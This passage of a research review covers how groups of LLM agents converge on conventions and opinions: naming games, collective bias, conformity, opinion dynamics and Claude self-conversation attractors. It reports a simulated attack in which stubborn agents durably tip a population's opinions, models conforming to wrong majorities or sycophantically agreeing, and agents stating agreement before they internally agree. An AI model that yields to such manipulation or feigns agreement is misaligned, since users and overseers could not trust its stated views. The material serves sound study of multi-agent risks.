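Their agents choose between two words and remember up to five games. Each game has four possible outcomes, because each of the two players can say either word. The number of possible records, including the empty one, is therefore 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. Flint and colleagues put each record into a prompt and read off the scores, called logits, that the model assigns to the two words at the point where its reply has to name one. If the scores are w_A and w_B and the temperature is T, the probability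 of A is

P(A) = e^(w_A/T) / (e^(w_A/T) + e^(w_B/T))

With scores of 2 and 1.5 and the study's temperature of 0.5, P(A) is 73%. A simulated agent only has to look up its record in the table and draw a word with the listed probability, so simulating thousands of agents takes almost no compute.

The shortcut appears to be sound. In the 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues compared the table with 1,000 live replies to each of 64 records, using Microsoft's Phi-4 and the words "his" and "her". The table and the replies differed at the 5% significance level for four records, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. Live groups also chose the favoured word about as often as simulated groups in the three cases they checked.

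The main experiment used Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning. For every model and pair, Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 groups of 24 agents. They found three ways in which a group's choice can depart from the first choices of its members:

- **Amplified:** Single Llama agents lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settle on "Mexican" more often than this lean would suggest.
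- **Created:** GPT-4o has no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups tend to settle on "African".
- **Reversed:** Single Llama agents prefer "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

When each agent has a fixed built-in preference, the basic naming game only amplifies that preference. The word a group of language models settles on also cannot be predicted from the agents' first choices. All four models have nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi-4 settle on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settle on "his".

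Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups ended on "African" rather than "White" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. For every model and word pair, groups above a certain size always settled on the same word if they agreed at all. That threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

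To explain this, Flint and colleagues derived an equation for an infinitely large group, in which chance no longer matters. Let x_k be the share of agents whose record is k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts the agents that leave record k because they play another game, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. An agent with record i meets one with record j at a rate proportional to x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has record k. This probability is calculated from the table of choice probabilities. For example, if the first agent says A with probability q_i and the second with probability q_j, the first adds "said A, heard B" to its record with probability q_i(1 − q_j). This approach, called mean-field theory, replaces individual encounters with averages over the whole group.

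The full system has 1,365 unknowns, but a much smaller case shows how it works. Suppose that agents remember only their last game and always repeat a word that matched. After a mismatch, an agent says A with probability a if it said A last time, and with probability b if it said B. Let s be the share of all choices that are A. Every mismatch involves one agent that said A and one that said B, and the equations reduce to

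ds/dt = (a + b − 1)s(1 − s)

If agents treat the words alike, b equals 1 − a and the right-hand side is zero, so the average stays the same and only chance can move the group, as in the voter model. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the bracket is 0.1, and a group whose first choices are evenly split reaches 99% for A after about 46 games per agent. A few chance matches on B can outweigh this weak pull toward A in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out and the pull determines the outcome.

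Flint and colleagues solved the equations numerically for agents that remember five games. In most cases, unanimity on the favoured word was stable, and in some of these, unanimity on the other word was stable too. When both are stable, the outcome depends on the records the group starts with. All the groups started with empty records, which is why large ones always reached the same outcome. A large group that started with records full of the other word might well keep it. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither unanimous state was stable, and large groups stayed mixed.

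Flint and colleagues call these departures from first choices collective misalignment, and like De Marzo and colleagues they make no claim about human values. Nothing in the game makes "her" a better or worse outcome than "his". City St George's, the University of London college where the project began, pointed out in a statement that safety evaluations almost always examine one agent alone or groups of one fixed size. A test with ten GPT-4o agents would have shown a moderate lean, though a deployment of 1,000 would be practically certain to settle on one particular word.

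Flint and colleagues also ran a variant in which agents briefly justified their choices. Groups again developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these preferences grew stronger as group size increased. The variant was too expensive to run in very large groups, and no one has tested whether reversals also occur when agents exchange reasons.

### When every agent sees every choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that larger groups had more difficulty agreeing, which seems to be the opposite conclusion about size. They reported this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, the preprint of a paper that appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Their agents don't play games in pairs or score points. As in the majority-following model, one agent at a time sees a list of all the others' current choices, which the prompt attributes to its friends, and chooses again without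 any record of earlier rounds.

Groups of 50 agents started evenly split, and each agent chose about ten times. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Across ten language models, the chance of choosing an option followed the S-shaped curve of a mathematical model of majority-following with no bias, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went against small majorities. De Marzo was referring to β, the strength of conformity, when he said in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that "a single measured number is enough to predict" a group's behaviour.

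β determines the largest group that can reach unanimity. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Unanimity comes quickly if this number is below 1, which requires β to exceed ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so it eventually drops below the threshold. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

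A group here fails to coordinate if it is not unanimous. If β were 3, a group of 1,000 would fail even though only two or three agents dissented at a time. Agreement breaks down in the ordinary sense only when β falls below 1, as it did for several of the weaker models.

The maximum group size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia compare it with Dunbar's number, an estimate of about 200 for the size of informal human groups, and note that the best models exceed it. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, cautions that people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents saw only lists of choices. The trend is also based on only a few models, none released after June 2024, and the fitted curve leaves out Claude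 3.5 Sonnet.

The single-number law also holds only when the options are meaningless. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia labelled their options k and z and randomly swapped the labels between prompts to cancel any remaining preference. When they used "yes" and "no", the agents preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted, even with the swapping. Most choices that agents make in practice are between meaningful options, as with Flint's word pairs.

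Both lines of research tested Llama 3 70B. When each agent saw the whole list, the model could reach unanimity only in groups of up to about 30, but in Ashery's pairwise game, groups of 200 agreed. An agent's prompt in the pairwise game never covers more than five past games, however large the group is. With the full list, the prompt grows with the group, and the model follows the majority less closely. Poor counting doesn't seem to be the reason, since models showed no major difference on simple counting tasks when the list got longer. A maximum group size found in one design therefore doesn't carry over to others, because it depends on what the agents see as well as on the model.

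### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In most working systems, an agent exchanges messages with only a few others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested groups of 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight networks, where each agent played only with its three neighbours. The agents chose from ten letters for the same payoffs as in Ashery and colleagues' study, but remembered two, five or ten games. Each of the 24 combinations of network and memory had 18 runs of 1,600 games.

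Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents and little clustering. The other four, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised, had longer paths and often tight clusters joined by a few bridges. The effect of memory on speed was opposite in the two kinds:

| Network | Games remembered | Successful games at the end | Games until the number of letters settled |
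|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Groups came closest to full agreement in decentralised networks when agents had short memories. Agents in these networks soon encounter letters from across the network, and a short memory makes them drop old ones quickly. When agents remember ten games, outdated ones stay in memory and slow agreement.

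In centralised networks with long memory, agents in each cluster kept encountering the same letter and quickly settled on it, but different clusters settled on different letters and kept them. When agents remembered only two games, the same networks took the longest of all to settle, probably because two games are too few to commit an agent to a local letter when its neighbours disagree. Agents on the bridges between clusters had the lowest success rates in every network, and a longer memory made this worse.

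A group can therefore look well coordinated while it is divided. In a clustered network, most games are between agents that use the same letter, so about nine in ten can succeed even though several letters survive. An engineer who monitored only the success of individual exchanges would miss the split.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested which simple rule best predicts an agent's choices. The rule that an agent picks the letter its partners used most often in the remembered games predicted better than the rule that it picks the letter that had earned it the most points. This fits Ashery and colleagues' finding that an agent copies its partner after a mismatch.

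The comparison between kinds of network uses only four examples of each, regardless of how many times each was run. The check on other models is also limited. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 records from the experiment to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% and 94.2% of cases. But Flint and colleagues' results show that models with nearly identical first choices can lead groups to opposite words, so models that match closely on single decisions may still produce different group outcomes.

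### Whether the models recognise the game

Versions of the naming game have been in print since 1995 and the experiment with people since 2015, so both are very likely in language models' training data. The models might be reproducing a known result instead of arriving at a convention through interaction.

Ashery and colleagues reply that knowing the game wouldn't help an agent choose a letter, because every letter earns the same payoff and there is no correct one to remember. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the payoffs favour one action. The researchers also ran controls with Llama 3. In one, they replaced the letters with random six-character strings between which the model had no initial preference. In others, they rewrote the prompt as a narrative or a list of bullet points. Groups still agreed and still favoured one option in every variation.

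These controls make it unlikely that the models had memorised a winning letter, but the models could still have learned a strategy. "Repeat what worked, and otherwise copy your partner" is sensible in any repeated coordination game, and all the prompts state the payoffs plainly enough for a model to apply it. However, Ashery and colleagues report that agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner, which one wouldn't expect from a model following a textbook solution.

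These games are weak evidence that language models can invent a way to coordinate, because the models may have brought the strategy with them. The strategy's origin doesn't matter for predicting whether groups of deployed agents will settle on shared words. Recognition of the game is also a poor explanation for collective bias, since nothing in the published game would lead Qwen groups to "her" and Llama groups to "his". A stronger control would keep the pairing and the memory but reward agents under an unfamiliar rule, such as one in which the matching word changes according to a hidden pattern. Copying a partner's last word would then fail, and any coordination that still emerged would be harder to attribute to a remembered strategy.

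## Experiments on opinions and majority pressure

An agent loses little by switching from one arbitrary letter to another, but a model usually leans one way on immigration or gun control before it sees what others think. Experiments with such opinions measure how far a majority can move models from their initial views. In some of them the agents also argue, so researchers can test whether arguments influence them more than the size of the majority does.

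### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

De Marzo and colleagues measured their majority-following curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as "open borders" and "closed borders", and six were trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

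The groups had 50 agents. The prompt listed the others' opinions next to random names and didn't explain the issue. If a reply matched neither opinion, the program kept the agent's previous opinion, so a model couldn't abstain.

Gemma 3 27B leans towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and groups that started evenly split always settled on it. Some runs ended on the other side when 70% of the agents started there, and virtually all did when 90% started there. The worked example with β = 2 and h = 0.2 behaves similarly, with a dividing point at 71.5%. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always settled on renewable energy, even when a large majority started on fossil fuels. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender pair either, so the risk of getting stuck depends on both the model and the question.

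De Marzo and colleagues fitted the conformity β and the bias h for each model and pair. According to their equations, groups could get stuck on the disfavoured side for more than 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini (also called ChatGPT in the paper). They tested this on 20 random pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The theoretical boundary separated the pairs whose groups stayed stuck from those whose groups recovered.

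These shares depend on the prompt as well as the model. When De Marzo and colleagues tried five different introductions to the list, the curve stayed S-shaped, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be at risk under one wording and safe under another. In the earlier work with meaningless labels, β fell as groups grew. Here, in groups of 20 to 500 agents, β held steady or rose slightly while the bias tended to shrink, which would make large groups somewhat easier to trap.

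De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable, partly because the larger model in a family usually had a higher β. This forecast has weak support, because the difference was large only for Qwen2.5 and all nine models were small or fast ones that answered with little or no reasoning.

### Adding and removing stubborn agents

De Marzo and colleagues simulated an attack by adding committed agents, which they call stubborn, and later removing them. In a group of 50 Gemma agents that favoured gender self-identification, adding 35 stubborn agents for biological sex classification (41% of the enlarged group) shifted the majority to that view. The original 50 kept their new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed.

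For the pair "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", the attackers outnumbered the ordinary agents by 225 to 50, but the group returned to renewable energy after the attackers had gone. The equations predict this recovery because the bias on this pair was above the critical value.

The researchers also varied the number of stubborn agents gradually, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The tipping points clustered around the predicted values, and in some cases a minority of under 10% was enough to tip the group. These runs may exaggerate how long a group resists change, because the program made only 50 updates after each adjustment before measuring the result. If one update means asking one agent, as elsewhere in the paper, about 36% of the agents (0.98⁵⁰) had not yet responded to the adjustment. Some of the difference between the results in the two directions could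 then be due to delay. The runs in which the attackers left altogether are more direct evidence of a lasting change.

### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues measure misalignment against the model's own bias, so a group that leans towards cats but gets stuck on dogs counts as misaligned. But they also describe the agents as individually aligned and warn that a tipped population would systematically deviate from human values. That follows only where the model's default matches human values, which the fitted bias doesn't measure. People disagree deeply about many of the pairs, including "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Naming an opinion in square brackets is also very different from acting on it.

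The results are more reassuring than the paper's warnings suggest, because the pairs most at risk are those on which a model has only a weak preference. Training a model firmly towards one answer may make groups of that model harder to trap on that question. On contested questions, though, whoever controls the opening opinions, or the list that agents see, could decide where a group ends up, which matters even when neither answer is clearly wrong.

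### Which majorities models follow

The list in these experiments gave an agent no useful information except how many others held each view. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) varied other features of the majority. It adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Twelve open-weight models had to match a line, a colour or a number of dots to one of two options. The researchers used only images that a model always judged correctly on its own, then added wrong answers from other participants to the prompt. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5 32B and the colour task.

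| Change in the prompt or task | Effect on conformity |
|---|---|
| More participants give the wrong answer, up to ten | rises steadily in most models; levels off after three or four in a few |
| A fifth of the participants answer correctly | falls markedly |
| Half of the participants answer correctly | almost disappears |
| The two colours are harder to tell apart | rises (rank correlation 0.97) |
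| Others will see the model's answer | rises in most models |
| Participants are scientists, judges or policemen | rises, by about 15% on average |
| Participants are children or chatbots | falls |
| Participants share the model's assigned group | rises, by nearly 60% in some cases |
| Participants are far away or answered earlier | falls, by up to about 30% |

Some of this looks like sensible use of evidence, since other people's answers deserve more weight when a task is hard or when they come from experts. The audience effect is harder to justify this way, because the participants' answers are equally informative whether or not the participants will see the model's reply. Bellina and colleagues compare the effect to the human wish to fit in. The models may simply be reproducing a pattern from human writing, and the experiment can't show which mechanism is at work.

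Across the models, the difficulty of an image predicted conformity, but a model's confidence, measured by the score it gave the correct option when alone, did not do so consistently. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) had found that Llama 3 8B conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity. The two results are compatible, because an accurate model may find fewer questions hard but still conform on those. The 2024 study also found that models conformed more when the other participants used a confident tone, and less after assistant training.

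Dissent doesn't always reduce conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed in 69.9% of cases when all six other agents agreed and in 32.6% when only three did. But Qwen2 72B's rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when a single agent dissented. The experiments by Soffer and colleagues with arbitrary group labels suggest that it matters who dissents. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.4% of trials, and in 22.5% when one member of the other group supported the correct answer.

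Soffer and colleagues also found that models followed a majority labelled as fellow AI systems in 17.4% of trials, compared with 13.3% for an unlabelled majority. Labelling the majority as human made no significant difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the low conformity to "chatbots" in Bellina and colleagues' study. Bellina and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to trust people over machines. Another possibility is that models may treat "chatbots" as a weak source but see a majority that shares their AI label as their own kind. Neither result is a safe guide to how agents treat each other until someone tests both wordings on the same models.

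### When agents argue

In 2024 Chuang and colleagues published an early study in which ten agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo discussed opinions in pairs over several rounds. The agents moved towards the scientific consensus, according to the summary in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025). The result left open whether the agents had persuaded each other or had each drifted back to the model's existing view.

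Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, tried to avoid this problem by using a question with no scientific answer, the ancient Ship of Theseus puzzle about whether a ship is still the same once all its parts have been replaced. Groups of 140 agents, running on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, held opinions on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each encounter, one agent argued for its opinion and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Accepting moved the listener one point towards the speaker, and rejecting moved it one point away.

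Groups usually converged on agreement with the statement. Cau and colleagues first attributed this partly to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The journal version of their paper, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), rejects that explanation because sycophantic agents would have accepted arguments from either side. According to a revised draft, Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from speakers who agreed with the statement more than the agents did, but as few as 20% from speakers who agreed with it less. Llama agents were less selective, so sycophancy describes them better than it does the Mistral agents.

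The draft's second argument against sycophancy is weaker. In a simulation where every agent always accepted, most of the population ended at strong disagreement. But agents that always accept should move as readily in one direction as the other, so from an even start the population shouldn't drift towards either end. The drift suggests that the update rule was lopsided, perhaps because it also moved agents that already had the same opinion. The acceptance rates don't depend on this rule.

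Some Mistral groups agreed that the ship is the same, and others agreed that it is different. They can't have been converging on a view about the ship, so much of the movement must have come from a tendency to agree with whatever statement they were given. Llama groups were more consistent, as they came to agree mildly or fully that the ship is the same and to disagree mildly that it is different. A neutral topic therefore removes bias about the topic itself but not the bias towards agreeing.

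A classifier marked about a fifth of the speakers' statements as logical fallacies, and listeners changed their opinions after 54% to 79% of these. Cau and colleagues conclude that fallacies measurably contribute to persuasion. The percentages alone can't establish this, because listeners changed their opinions often overall, and the figures include shifts away from the speaker's position. Testing the claim would require comparing fallacies with sound arguments for the same position.

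### Separating influence from prior leanings

Brockers and colleagues designed their study to separate these explanations. They assigned each of two agents an opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and let them talk for five rounds. After each round, they asked each agent for its current opinion, then removed the question from the agent's record so that it couldn't affect the conversation. They tested six models on 12 topics, using every combination of starting opinions.

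Two agents can converge without influencing each other. Suppose a model's default opinion on some topic is +1.5, and each agent moves 40% of the way toward it every round. Agents that start at −1 and +1 are at 0 and 1.2 after one round, and less than 0.2 apart after five. An observer who saw only the shrinking gap might conclude that they had persuaded each other.

To tell the forces apart, Brockers and colleagues model the change in an agent's opinion x as a sum of four pulls. In simplified form,

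Δx = a(y − x) + c(b − x) + g(2 − x) + k(y₀ − x)

The first term is the pull of the partner's current opinion y, the second is the pull of the model's default b on the topic, and the third is a pull towards agreeing with any statement. The fourth is the pull of the opening opinion y₀ and applies only to the agent that speaks second. The weights a, c, g and k measure the strength of these pulls, each of which fades over the rounds at its own rate.

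The experiment can estimate the four weights because it varies the agents' starting opinions and the wording of the statement separately. If an agent that starts at −1 moves further when its partner starts at +2 rather than 0, the difference is evidence of the partner's influence, since the model's default is the same in both cases. Reversing the statement separates the second and third pulls. A model biased toward the view that climate change is important should agree with "Climate change is an important issue" and disagree with its negation, while a model biased toward agreeing will agree with both.

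In all six models, the pull of the default explained more of the change in opinion than any other factor. Defaults were strong on questions with a scientific consensus and close to neutral on matters of taste. The partner's influence came second in most models. The pull towards agreement was nearly as large as those two in Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative in Qwen2.5 7B, which tended to disagree. The pull of the opening opinion predicted very little. Most of the change happened in the first round or two.

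In GPT-4o mini and Grok, the partner's influence tended to be stronger than the pull of the default. But these two models also changed their opinions least, and Brockers and colleagues point out that the influence looks large partly because the models' biases are so small. The result is therefore not good evidence that better models are more influenced by their partners.

They also showed that training can change the opinion a model drifts towards. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of agreement and trained a separate copy of the model Mixtral on 725 messages from each level. The copies drifted towards the opinions they had been trained on, including strong disagreement, which the original model failed to hold. This is better evidence that the drift comes from training than any statistical fit to conversations.

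The equation still assumes that each pull grows in proportion to distance. An agent may also drift because its assigned opinion influences it less as the transcript grows, and the equation would include that drift in the pull towards the default. A control in which agents keep writing without a partner, like the solitary reflections in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, would measure this drift directly.

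Other researchers choose topics on which models should have little prior opinion, as in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), but the Ship of Theseus results show the limits of this method. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, found that agents deciding how much money to give a project also leaned towards caution and ethical concerns, and such biases are hard to remove by changing the topic. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers must run several models through the same procedure before attributing an outcome to any one of them. Mixing models in one group only partly solves the problem of shared biases. De Marzo and colleagues found that the biases of most pairs of models correlate positively across topics,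 so agents from different companies may agree for the same reasons as copies of one model do.

### Stated and internal agreement

An agent can say that it agrees before its internal state looks like agreement. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss for ten rounds which of two options to choose. Each reply ended with a decision, A or B, which the program deleted before passing the text to the partner, so the agents exchanged arguments without explicit votes. The study used Ministral 3 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B.

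The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, when it committed to A or B. They then trained a linear classifier to separate turns in which an agent agreed with its partner from turns in which it didn't, and used the classifier's score as a measure of internal agreement. In single conversations the score was very noisy and reversed direction in more than half of the turns, even though agents seldom changed their stated decisions.

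Simhi and colleagues found patterns only when they pooled many conversations. They compared the scores of agents that had just switched sides with those of agents that had agreed with their partners from the start. The scores differed clearly at the switch and became more alike over the next three turns, but remained distinguishable. Agents also hedged more after switching.

The agents may have given in first and been persuaded later. But an agent that has just switched still has the opposing persona and its own earlier arguments in its prompt, which alone could make its activations differ from those of an agent that agreed from the beginning. The lag is a good reason not to treat a stated agreement as settled, but the score is too noisy to show whether a particular agent means what it says.

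### Reasons against a head count

Simhi and colleagues also found that they could predict the average level of agreement without looking at the arguments. Let b be the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round, and a the chance that an agreeing pair splits. If all pairs start in disagreement, the share that agree after t rounds is

p(t) = [b/(a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

With b = 0.2 and a = 0.05, for example, 61% of pairs agree after five rounds. When fitted to the real conversations, the formula missed the observed share by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a constant rate. The arguments may still matter, since better ones might raise b, but a smooth rise in agreement is weak evidence of what was persuasive.

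In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) made a more direct comparison. They placed 100 agents in a network and had neighbours argue about the Ship of Theseus. In half of the conditions, the listener also saw how opinions were distributed among all its neighbours. The models were Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

When Gemma agents saw only each other's arguments, their opinions barely changed. A group in which half strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed was still evenly split after 100 rounds, and a 90-to-10 split also persisted. When the agents also saw a tally of their neighbours' opinions, many changed sides if enough links connected the two sides. In a network that linked only agents with opposite opinions, most of the group ended up agreeing, although only 30% had strongly agreed at the start. The tally there pushed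 both sides to switch because every agent's neighbours initially disagreed with it, and the models' preference for agreeing with the statement probably explains why the group moved towards agreement. When agents had only like-minded neighbours, the two sides stayed almost perfectly separate.

Llama agents readily changed their views in response to arguments alone, whereas Gemma agents needed to see the tally as well. For Llama, the tally mainly strengthened the shift towards agreement. Both models were most likely to adopt a speaker's view when most of their neighbours were already closer to it. The experiment covers one puzzle and two very small models, and it has no condition in which agents see the tally without an argument.

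It also doesn't test whether the quality of the reasons matters. A sentence such as "I disagree, because the planks are new" contains both an opinion and a reason, and a model might respond only to the opinion. Experimenters could test this by replacing a good argument with an irrelevant one of the same length and tone while keeping the number of supporters fixed. If agents switched equally often in both cases, they would be treating the argument only as another expression of support.

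## Open-ended conversations between two models

The opinion experiments gave agents a question to settle. Some researchers instead connect two models with almost no instructions to see where the conversation goes. Many of these conversations develop much the same pattern. Researchers call this kind of pattern an attractor, a term from the mathematics of changing systems, because conversations enter it from many starting points and then tend to stay in it.

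### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety and testing report that Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, giving them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

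Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95%. Emoji use varied much more. Folded hands appeared in 42.5% of conversations and the Hindu om symbol in 32%. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses.

Later accounts tend to overstate how often the full pattern occurs. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* puts it at about 100% of open-ended conversations, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts it at more than 90%. Anthropic gives 90% to 100% for talk about consciousness, but says only "most" for the cosmic stage.

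When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. That stage may therefore depend on software that keeps prompting the copies for replies after they have reached a natural end to the conversation.

The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, in which Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one test, it began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with short lines in the style of Zen Buddhism. These tests are better evidence of an attractor than the free conversations because they started with very different tasks and roles, while an open-ended prompt to two AI systems already invites them to talk about being AI systems.

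### How the theme changed between models

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several of its models. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each, using different phrasings of an instruction to act freely. The results for three of the models were:

| Model | Most common topic | A common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | cosmic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
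| Claude Opus 4.6 | how far the exchange is a performance (46%) | single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular talk about failing to end the conversation (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that mostly discussed the conversation itself, which it did in half its runs.

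The subject changed less than these labels suggest. Mythos Preview's "uncertainty" is mostly about its own experience, and in a typical opening it asks what its partner's experience is like right now. Opus 4 opened by asking what kind of consciousness or experience its partner had. A classifier that assigns each conversation one main topic can put these openings in different categories, although the questions are nearly the same. Mythos Preview's tone is clearly different, since it asks its partner not to give a rehearsed answer.

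The endings changed more. No model from the 4.5 generation onward showed the bliss pattern in 200 conversations, so each model's true rate is probably below about 1.5%. The 32% for Opus 4.1 isn't directly comparable with the "most" for Opus 4, because the 2026 card describes the pattern more narrowly, as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together about self-doubt and then tried to say goodbye. One sent a handshake and promised that any further symbol would be the last word. The other thanked it, and the first replied with a turtle. The software ran the conversation for a fixed number of turns, so neither copy could stop, which explains at least part of this ending.

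Anthropic also noticed that conversations lacked direction. Some pairs began by inventing a small task for themselves, but this structure faded within a few turns, and they either tried to finish or started repeating themselves.

Anthropic dropped the experiment from its next system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has no section on self-interaction, and neither do the cards for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. At least the two Fable cards still include a score for "spiritual behavior" (unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritual proclamations about the cosmos). An AI investigator puts Claude through prepared scenarios, and another model assigns the score. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this score and its other welfare measures did not vary meaningfully between the models it compared. This result is weak evidence of what two copies of Fable 5.1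 would do if left alone, because the investigator steers the conversation.

There is less evidence about other companies' models. In February 2026 a user named Bricknell posted *Mapping LLM attractor states* on the forum LessWrong. According to Ko and Geiping, the post found several clusters in conversations with DeepSeek-V3, and the opening conversation predicted which cluster a run would reach. The experiment was small and informal, but it suggests that a model can have more than one attractor.

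### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping ran a more controlled comparison with seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Pairs of agents debated 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns each. One agent supported a statement and the other opposed it, and each received reasons for its side. Ko and Geiping compared self-play, in which both agents used the same model, with mixed-play between different models.

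The researchers used a small text-comparison model to turn each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and wording have similar lists. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. To reduce differences between topics, the researchers subtracted each topic's average from the replies on that topic. An agent's endpoint is the position of its last reply.

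In self-play, the models' replies started close together and moved apart over the debate, towards regions typical of each model. The same happened when Ko and Geiping removed the opposing roles and asked both agents just to discuss the topic. When they repeated some debates with different random draws, the replies ended in similar regions.

Their numerical test of separation is weaker evidence than these repetitions. It divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's endpoints. This score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two clusters equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both. Ko and Geiping nevertheless treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, though two clusters with the same centre and spread would score 2. Grok, Nemotron, GPT-4.1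 nano and Claude Opus 4.5, which they tested only in shorter self-play debates, all scored between 1.5 and 1.9.

To measure influence, let s_A and s_B be the endpoints of models A and B in self-play, and let m_A and m_B be their endpoints when they debate each other. Contraction is the share of the original distance that disappears:

C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

Pull measures how far a model moves along the straight line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's:

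α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The raised dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A pull of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and a pull of 1 means it moved the whole way.

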